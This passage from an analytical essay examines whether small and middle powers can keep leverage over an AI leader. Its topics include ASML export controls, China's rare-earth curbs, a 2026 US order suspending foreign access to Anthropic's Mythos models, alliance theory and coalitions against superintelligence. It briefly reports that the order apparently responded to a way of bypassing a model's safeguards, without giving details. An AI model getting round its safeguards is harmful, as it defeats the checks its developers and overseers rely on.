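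Leicht doubts in *Cut Off* that being a customer gives a country much protection. Microsoft could sell another copy of its software abroad at almost no cost, but each additional user of an AI model takes up scarce chips, so a company that already has more demand than it can serve loses little by turning a country away.

### What the Netherlands gained from its monopoly

The Netherlands is a strong test of whether owning a chokepoint protects a small country, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines and would be extremely hard to replace. For *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan interviewed former senior American and Dutch officials about the 2022 to 2024 negotiations, in which the United States pressed the Dutch to stop selling China an older type of machine. China accounted for 70 percent of ASML's sales of that type in 2024, so the Dutch had a lot to lose.

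The Dutch gave way in stages. They agreed to restrictions in January 2023, imposed them that June and extended them in September 2024. In between, they licensed ASML to keep shipping, and China's share of the company's sales roughly doubled, to 29 percent in 2023. The Dutch revoked some of the licences after Washington complained. Throughout, the United States could have claimed control over the machines directly, under what one official called a "pistol on the table", a rule that covers foreign goods made with American technology.

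None of the American officials said that fear of Dutch retaliation had made them hold back. They mainly cited the value the Biden administration placed on its alliances, and several regretted not having pushed harder. The Netherlands could have hurt the United States by withholding EUV machines, but only by ruining ASML, whose machines contain a light source made in San Diego. The evidence has limits, since the Dutch never threatened to retaliate and officials may not admit to having feared it. But it suggests that the alliance restrained Washington more than the monopoly did, and a future American government may care less about allies.

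Dylan concludes that a chokepoint gives a country real leverage only if the stronger state cannot easily find a substitute, would lose more than the weaker state from a cut-off, and could not defeat the cut-off by retaliating elsewhere. China met these conditions in 2025. In April, after President Trump raised tariffs, it began requiring export licences for several rare earths and for magnets containing them. Ford had to stop a Chicago factory for a week in May. The United States lowered its tariffs that month, and in July it lifted restrictions on sales of chip-design software to China. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) notes that the United States also reversed a licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 chips. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to a deal on magnets. When China announced much wider controls in October, the two governments agreed on a one-year truce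 within weeks.

Rare earths bring China little revenue, so withholding them cost it far less than an embargo on EUV machines would cost the Dutch. China could also absorb American retaliation because it has a huge economy and nuclear weapons. Few laggards have either, so China's success is better evidence about near rivals than about countries like Kenya.

### Losing access to the best models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) describes access as limited to an approved list and a single American data-centre region. Leicht writes that allied governments found only American corporations on the list of partners. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, the company later added organisations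 whose software is so widely used that an attack on it could be catastrophic.

The US government's order of 12 June, which cut off foreign access to Mythos and Fable, was far broader. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order applied even to the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone, including Americans. The company said the government had given no specific details of its concern but seemed to be reacting to a way to bypass one model's safeguards.

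Some early testers, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, kept an earlier version of Mythos, while the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access (Constantin, *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, 2026). Washington then let a small group of American security firms back in before lifting the controls on 30 June. It reserved the right to restore the controls, and some European lawmakers called the American power to shut off access a "kill switch" (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, three months after Anthropic had promised it (Euronews, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later*, 2026). By then there was a newer version, 5.1, which remained closed to the agency (Nieuws.nl, *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI*, 2026).

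The order hurt an American company and was not an attempt to win concessions from Europe. It lasted less than three weeks, which fits Ball's view that the leading state's firms need the foreign market. But American firms regained access first, while a European agency responsible for defending 27 countries had to wait.

The United States has also used technology to bargain over other matters. In a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht recalled that American negotiators had brought food safety standards into talks on a technology agreement with Britain. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August, to countries that had endorsed an American statement on AI. The draft described joining Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing AI supply chains, as incompatible with joining "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's.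 Reuters could not establish whether the government would send the letter.

### How faster growth weakens the restraint

Lost trade matters less to an economy that can quickly grow back. Suppose, as a deliberately severe assumption, that a war or embargo cut the leader's output to a third. In a 2018 review, the economists Arnaud Costinot and Andrés Rodríguez-Clare found estimates that losing all foreign trade would cost Americans the equivalent of 2 to 8 percent of GDP, allowing time to adjust. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cut American output by 6.7 percent in its first year.

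If output falls to a third of its old level, it has to triple to recover, which takes log₂(3), or about 1.6, doublings. Recovering from an 8 percent loss takes about 0.12 doublings.

| Time for output to double | Recovery after falling to a third | Recovery after an 8 percent loss |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 48 years | 3.6 years |
| 10 years | 16 years | 14 months |
| 1 year | 19 months | 6 weeks |
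| 1 month | 7 weeks | 4 days |

If a government destroyed two thirds of its country's economy, recovery would take decades at today's growth rates, but if output doubled every year, the economy might recover before the next election.

The calculation understates the loss because it treats the leader as recovered once output returns to its old level, while a near rival that stayed out of the war would have kept growing. If the leader began with twice the rival's output and fell to a third of its previous level, it would have two thirds of the rival's output, and that ratio would persist as long as both grew at the same rate. Fast growth therefore makes it easier to accept the loss of trade with a laggard only if no near rival can take advantage.

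Losing foreign suppliers might also slow the leader's growth. Suppose that the leader's output was doubling every year, and that losing Dutch machines and Taiwanese chips made it double every two years instead. After five years, output would have grown 5.7-fold instead of 32-fold, leaving it at less than a fifth of what it could have been. The faster the economy can grow, the more the leader loses from missing anything that growth requires. Its suppliers are therefore safest until the leader has enough machines to build more without them.

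### What middle powers can do

Governments that cannot match the United States or China have mostly looked for ways to make themselves needed. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) calls for "sovereign AI" strategies, which let a country shape, develop and use AI in its own interests. A country could align with a superpower, specialise in one part of the supply chain, share sovereignty with others, or hedge by using AI from several countries.

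According to Chatham House, energy may give middle powers the most leverage, because it could be the main limit on AI by 2030. But many countries can sell energy, so the leader could play suppliers off against each other. Hedging is also getting harder. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) describes how South Korea, Singapore and India gain influence by delaying commitments and cooperating selectively with both sides. The draft Pax Silica letter targets this flexibility.

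Leicht argues that when intelligence is abundant, the capacity to make and test what AI systems design, such as robots and medicines, will still be scarce. He expects factories that can act on an AI's suggestions and return data on the results to be almost as hard to build as the AI. He therefore advises countries to modernise their plants and to stop foreign investors from buying them cheaply. He also recommends that a country able to get a gigawatt data centre running within one to two years host it for an American AI company, in return for access to the same models the company sells at home. The company would then have its own reason to lobby Washington against cutting off the country's access.

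Such a deal would have helped little against an order like June's, which also covered the American market. Leicht replies that access on equal terms is meant to prevent an economic gap and cannot guarantee access in a security crisis. He also concedes that the United States could still cut a country off with much less harm to itself than the country could inflict in return.

In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) think middle powers can compete, and even lead, in using the best AI in their governments and economies. To do so, they also need access to that AI. Leicht considers a frontier model of their own the only real insurance against losing that access, and estimates that a group of countries would need about $500 billion over four years to build one. He doubts they will, partly because they would need about three million advanced chips, which the United States could refuse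 to export.

Brookings proposes that European, Japanese and South Korean governments pool purchases by committing part of their budgets to each other's suppliers. Those firms could then borrow against the orders, as Airbus did when it was starting out. EU public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on goods and services, compared with the €10 billion in public money behind the EU's current tender for large AI data centres. Brookings would concentrate on hospitals, power grids, railways and other systems where buyers care who controls the software. This could reduce dependence but not end it. Noetra, the Japanese project that Brookings suggests as a starting point, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors.

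Davidson's Forethought essay goes furthest. He too wants middle powers to host data centres, and he suggests that they buy large stakes in AI companies in return for guarantees. The threat he proposes, turning to China, would mean selling chips and chipmaking equipment there instead of to the United States. The Dutch case suggests how Washington might respond, since ASML's machines depend on American parts. A country that switched might also end up dependent on China. Leicht warns in *The Awareness Gap* that China could offer desperate countries AI infrastructure on terms that tie them to it permanently.

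Davidson discusses kill switches that would let allies destroy American data centres if they lost access to AI. These are meant to restrain the leader once it no longer needs its suppliers. Unlike a fine or a bad reputation, losing data centres would not become trivial as the leader grew richer. He credits the AI Futures Project with the idea of kill switches and also mentions putting data centres where they are easy to attack, such as in space.

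The switches would have to reach nearly all of the leader's computing power, and the leader would have good reason to build data centres its allies did not know about. Allies who suspected this might be tempted to use the switches while they still worked, and the same temptation drives preventive war. A near rival might also try to steal the means of triggering them. Davidson expects governments to consider the switches only once they understand what AI can do, and by then the leader might have little reason to accept them.

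### When machines replace foreign workers and suppliers

Davidson has some hope that access to AI would be enough to keep middle powers prosperous. AI creates value only when combined with factories, skilled people and trusted brands, most of which are outside the United States, and the makers of general-purpose technologies often keep only a small part of the gains. This would hold as long as foreign factories and skills are hard to replace. Reed, summarising Leicht's interview, notes that the United States has an incentive to rebuild its own industry and cut other countries out.

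Trade could continue long after it had stopped restraining the leader. Suppose imports take up 10 percent of the leader's spending, and making the same goods at home would cost twice as much. Losing the imports would cost the leader about 10 percent of its spending. If robots then brought the home price down to 5 percent above the import price, the leader might still buy just as much from abroad, since imports would still be slightly cheaper, but losing them would cost it only 0.5 percent of its spending. A laggard whose exports were growing quickly could easily believe, wrongly, that they protected it.

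Robots cannot make land, mineral deposits or a useful location, so a laggard that had these would still have something to sell. But these are also the things an invader can most easily exploit. Other goods, such as music, handmade clothes and holidays, need willing people. Leicht expects these to keep some value, but points out that even in tourist countries, tourism rarely makes up more than a tenth of the economy. The leader's citizens might miss these goods but not be willing to give up much for them.

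A lagging state that owned shares in the leader's companies would benefit from growth it had no part in producing. But the leader's courts and government decide whether foreign shareholders get paid. In 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves, most of it held in Europe.

Automation would also make the leader and its near rival less dependent on each other. The United States is paying for rare-earth mines and magnet factories, and China is paying for its own chip industry. If both succeed, neither will be able to stop the other's factories as China stopped Ford's in 2025, and each will have less to lose from a war. By Copeland's reasoning, each would also have one less reason to start a war, because it would have less to fear from a cut-off in trade. The most dangerous time may be before either has finished, when both still depend on the trade and neither expects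 it to last.

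## Whether weaker states combine against the leader

A weak state with no nuclear weapons and nothing the leader needs could still look for allies. The leader may be stronger than any other state but weaker than all of them together. Scholars have argued for decades about whether the other states would unite against it, and whether such an alliance would make the world safer.

### The case for balancing

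Waltz's balance-of-power theory predicts that states will resist one that grows too strong by arming themselves or forming alliances, as European states did against Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), Waltz called a world with a single great power the least durable arrangement. He argued that dominant states exhaust themselves by taking on too many tasks abroad, and that weaker states worry about what a dominant state will do later even if it behaves with restraint. Waltz admitted that his theory could not predict when the balance would return.

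Waltz named China and Japan among the likely next great powers, and expected Japan to build nuclear weapons eventually. He was right about China. Japan still has no nuclear weapons and remains an American ally, while NATO has grown from 19 members to 32. China and Russia cooperate closely, but neither has promised to fight for the other. Most of the balancing since 2000 has therefore come from China's growth, which does not help a country like Peru. Waltz conceded that weak and divided states may find it impossible to combine against a dominant one, citing the Western Hemisphere as an example.

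### Why an alliance may never form

Brooks and Wohlforth argue in *World Out of Balance* (2008) that Waltz's theory applies only to a state that is still trying to become dominant. Once a state is dominant, they think, each further increase in its power makes resistance less likely, because matching it costs too much. In 2006 the United States spent almost twice as much on its military as the other six major powers put together. Four of those six were its allies, and the other two, China and Russia, together spent 16 percent as much as it did.

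Allies also have a reason to let each other do the work. Suppose ten laggards each value their independence at 40, and any one of them can spend 3 on a joint defence that raises every member's chance of staying independent by 5 percentage points. That gain is worth 20 to the group but only 2 to the state that pays for it, so each waits for the others. The members must also agree on who leads. NATO managed this in the Cold War because the United States led it and carried much of the burden, and a coalition against the United States would have no such member. States also tend to fear their neighbours more than a power across an ocean. If Japan armed itself against the United States, it would alarm China and South Korea long before it worried the United States.

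Suppose the leader has a share x of the world's power and, because of these problems, the others can combine only a fraction e of their own. They can match the leader only if e(1 − x) is at least x, that is, if x is at most e / (1 + e).

| Share of their power the others can use together | Largest leader they can match |
|---|---|
| 100% | 50% of world power |
| 50% | 33% |
| 25% | 20% |

The historical record fits this pessimism, at least for leaders like the United States. In *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, Levy and Thompson (2010) found that over five centuries, states often combined against the strongest land power in Europe, but much less often against the leading sea power in the wider world. The more concentrated global power became, the fewer and smaller the opposing coalitions were, and states were more likely to ally with the leading sea power than against it. Levy and Thompson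 argue that this is because sea powers want access to markets more than they want other great powers' territory. A leader in AI might be less reassuring if its robots could land anywhere and its factories needed foreign land and ore. Distant states would then have the same reasons to fear it that Austria had to fear Napoleon.

### Whether a large gap brings peace

A. F. K. Organski, an American political scientist, rejected the idea that a balance of power keeps the peace. His power transition theory, first set out in 1958, holds that a dominant state is safe from challenge while it is far ahead. The danger comes when a rising state that dislikes the existing rules catches up, which his followers usually take to begin at about 80 percent of the leader's power. Organski and Jacek Kugler tested this in *The War Ledger* (1980). In their data, the strongest states fought each other only when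 one was overtaking another, and in only about half of the ten cases where that happened.

Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, applied similar reasoning to the United States after the Cold War and predicted that its dominance would be both peaceful and durable. He argued that no other state could win a contest for leadership, so none would start one. The United States could also settle quarrels among other states, since everyone would know that the side it backed would win. He thought the main threat was that the United States might withdraw from world affairs.

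Monteiro agrees that great powers cannot fight each other when there is only one, but denies that such a world is peaceful. The United States was at war for 13 of the 22 years from 1990 to 2011, and he compares this record with earlier periods. A "great-power year" in the table is one year for one great power.

| Period | Great powers | Great-power years spent at war | New wars per 100 great-power years |
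|---|---|---|---|
| 1816–1945 | Several | 18% | 4.2 |
| 1946–89 | Two | 16% | 3.4 |
| 1990–2011 | One | 59% | 18.2 |

The comparison exaggerates the change because the Cold War figure averages two superpowers, and nearly all of its 14 war years were American, in Korea and Vietnam. For the United States alone, the share of years at war roughly doubled, from about 30 percent to 59 percent. The last row also covers only four wars by one country, so it is hard to separate the effects of dominance from the choices of particular presidents. But the pattern continued after 2011. If the Afghan war counts until the withdrawal, the United States was at war for 23 of the 32 years to 2021.

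Monteiro attributes this to weak states having lost their protectors. When two superpowers competed, a threat to a small state could bring in the other superpower, which made both more careful. With only one great power, a state that defies it has no such protector. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, lamented, "We don't have a patron anymore." When NATO bombed Serbia in 1999, Serbia counted on Russia, but Russia ended up pressing it to accept NATO's terms. A state without a protector has a strong reason to seek nuclear weapons, and the great power has a strong reason to stop it, which can lead to a preventive war.

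Monteiro argues that withdrawal by the leader would not bring peace either, because regional powers would then fight each other. India and Pakistan fought over Kargil, in Kashmir, while the United States was busy in Kosovo, although Pakistan had planned the operation years before.

| Theory | Peace under a large gap | Durability | When balancing becomes hopeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance of power | Doubtful, because the leader acts unchecked | Low | No fixed point, but weak and divided states may never manage it |
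| Power transition | Yes, until a challenger catches up | As long as the leader grows as fast as its rivals | Does not depend on alliances |
| Wohlforth's version of preponderance | Yes | High | Once the leader is ahead in every kind of power, as the United States was by 2006 |
| Monteiro's theory | No, the leader fights weak states | Possible | From the start, for weak states without a protector |

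None of these theories guarantees that weak states will survive. Waltz's comes closest, since a restored balance would give them another power to turn to. Monteiro thinks nuclear states are safe and the rest depend on the leader's goodwill. Because nuclear states can already deter the leader, they have little reason to form a coalition against it, so its position may last. In his 2014 book, *Theory of Unipolar Politics*, he accordingly expects American preponderance to be potentially durable but full of conflict. He adds in the earlier article that his theory would stop applying if the leader could disarm every other nuclear state. That case matters most for AI, and it would leave no state able to balance against the leader.

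### How much time AI would leave

Waltz could predict that weaker states would combine against a leader without saying when, because dominant states have usually taken decades to pull ahead. Suppose instead that the leader starts with a quarter of world output, and that AI doubles the leader's output relative to everyone else's each year. Even if the rest of the world united perfectly, it would fall behind after 19 months. If the others could combine only half their strength, they would fall behind after 7 months.

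Alliances seldom form quickly. The British foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, called for a union of western Europe in January 1948, and the NATO treaty followed in April 1949. That was quick for an alliance, but two world wars had already taught the members what to fear. Governments facing an AI leader would have to act on a forecast, before the leader had done anything to them, and many would still hope to become its favoured client.

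Weaker states may not need to match the leader in everything. In *The Long Unipolar Moment?* (2023), an exchange about Brooks and Wohlforth's view that the United States is still far ahead, a critic argues that a country needs enough "good enough" technology, and that China makes a great deal of it. This is plausible while AI improves at its present pace, since Chinese models are months behind and China has many factories. It is less plausible if a lead of a few months can produce weapons that older weapons cannot stop.

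### Fifty-one out of a hundred

A coalition can also be the dominant party. In a Forethought essay on outgrowing the world, Davidson imagines 100 parties with equal shares of world output. Since a bloc needs more than half of output to outgrow the rest, 51 of them could trade only with each other and leave the other 49 behind. But then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. If this continued, the bloc would shrink to 14, 8, 5, 3 and finally 2 equal parties, neither able to outgrow the other. A member of the original 51 would have about a 4 percent chance of lasting to the end, so it might prefer that the process never start.

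Foresight would not protect all 100, however. If three parties are left, two can drop the third. If four are left, dropping anyone takes three, and one of those three should realise that the other two would drop it next and refuse, so a group of four holds together. The same reasoning makes groups of 8, 16, 32 and 64 stable, so 64 parties could leave the other 36 behind without much fear of a further split. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin proved a general version of this result in 2008, for groups whose members can combine to remove each other from power.

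Davidson offers four reasons why a bloc might go ahead anyway. Its members might accept the risk, as people who stage coups do. They might share an ideology, such as democracy, and trust that no faction would later form around a different ideology. They might use AI to make binding promises to stay together. Or the winner might be a single country, whose government could stop half of its economy from breaking away. He finds shared ideology and a single government the most convincing.

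That country's single government does not protect its allies. If the United States produces 25 percent of world output and its main allies 27, its economy has to grow only about 8 percent more than theirs before it could leave them behind too. This could happen without any faction forming, and the allies would have helped cause it by excluding everyone else. As for ideology, Waltz points out that the last four grand coalitions, two against Napoleon and one in each world war, collapsed after they won. NATO outlived the Soviet Union, but he attributes that mainly to American wishes, which may change.

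### A coalition to prevent superintelligence

In 2025 Amadori and colleagues, who had described the Vassal's Wager, proposed that middle powers unite before any state gets so far ahead. Members would sign a binding agreement to stop anyone, including the superpowers, from developing superintelligence. They would ban exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and restrict imports of AI services from them. A state that pursued dangerous research would face penalties rising from tighter controls to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could treat the research as an imminent armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

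The agreement would take effect once its members had 20 percent of world output and 20 percent of the world's people, so it could start without a superpower. As it grew, states outside it would lose more, and a superpower might eventually join to isolate its rival. The fixed thresholds and joint penalties are meant to keep states from waiting for one another to join, because no member would have to face retaliation alone.

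The states with the most leverage over chips could not meet the entry terms by themselves. The European Union, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan produce roughly a quarter of world output but have only about 8 percent of the world's people. Adding India would be enough, but India has gained influence by avoiding such commitments. Members would also have to give up the best AI, most of which comes from American companies, while states outside kept using it. The United States could reward the first member to leave, and its pressure on the Netherlands over chipmaking machines suggests how hard it can press a single ally. The threat of self-defence matters most against a nuclear superpower, but it is weakest there because few members could attack a superpower's data centres and survive the retaliation.

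Amadori and colleagues themselves emphasise that trade penalties have a timing problem. Once a superpower believes superintelligence is close, it may accept enormous temporary losses for a chance of total victory. The penalties can therefore work only before then, when governments have the least reason to think them necessary.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about AI escaping human control, proposes that the United States and China, rather than middle powers, lead a coalition to restrict large training runs and dangerous research. MIRI argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing could detect and deter countries that carried on. A coalition that included both superpowers would already be close to having that control. But the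 two would have to agree to stop competing, and the middle-power plan was proposed because they may not.

### One leader or two

Weak states would probably have more freedom in a world with two leaders of similar strength than in a world with one. Yugoslavia broke with Stalin in 1948 and stayed independent, partly because the United States was willing to send it aid. Weak states can also use one leader's offer to get better terms from the other. Waltz notes that the two superpowers constrained each other during the Cold War, and that the United States could act as it pleased afterwards.

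A second leader helps only those states it is willing to protect. In 1956 Hungary tried to leave the Soviet bloc, and Soviet troops crushed the revolt while the United States did not intervene. China is already a close rival to the United States in AI, but neither China nor Russia sent forces to defend Iran in June 2025 or Venezuela in January 2026. Two leaders can also divide weaker states between them, as Germany and the Soviet Union did with Poland in 1939, and their rivalry can bring war to a client state, as it did in Korea and Vietnam. A second leader gives weaker states more room, but it also raises the risk of a war between the leaders, which would be far worse than any war a single leader has to fight. A rival that saw itself falling behind would have a reason to start one.

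Weaker states' room to bargain also depends on the two leaders staying close. A laggard can credibly threaten to switch sides only while both sides have something to offer. Davidson's plan for middle powers, in the Forethought newsletter, relies on this threat and assumes that either the United States or China could still win the race. But it also calls for middle powers to help the United States beat China, and if they succeed, they will have no other side to turn to.
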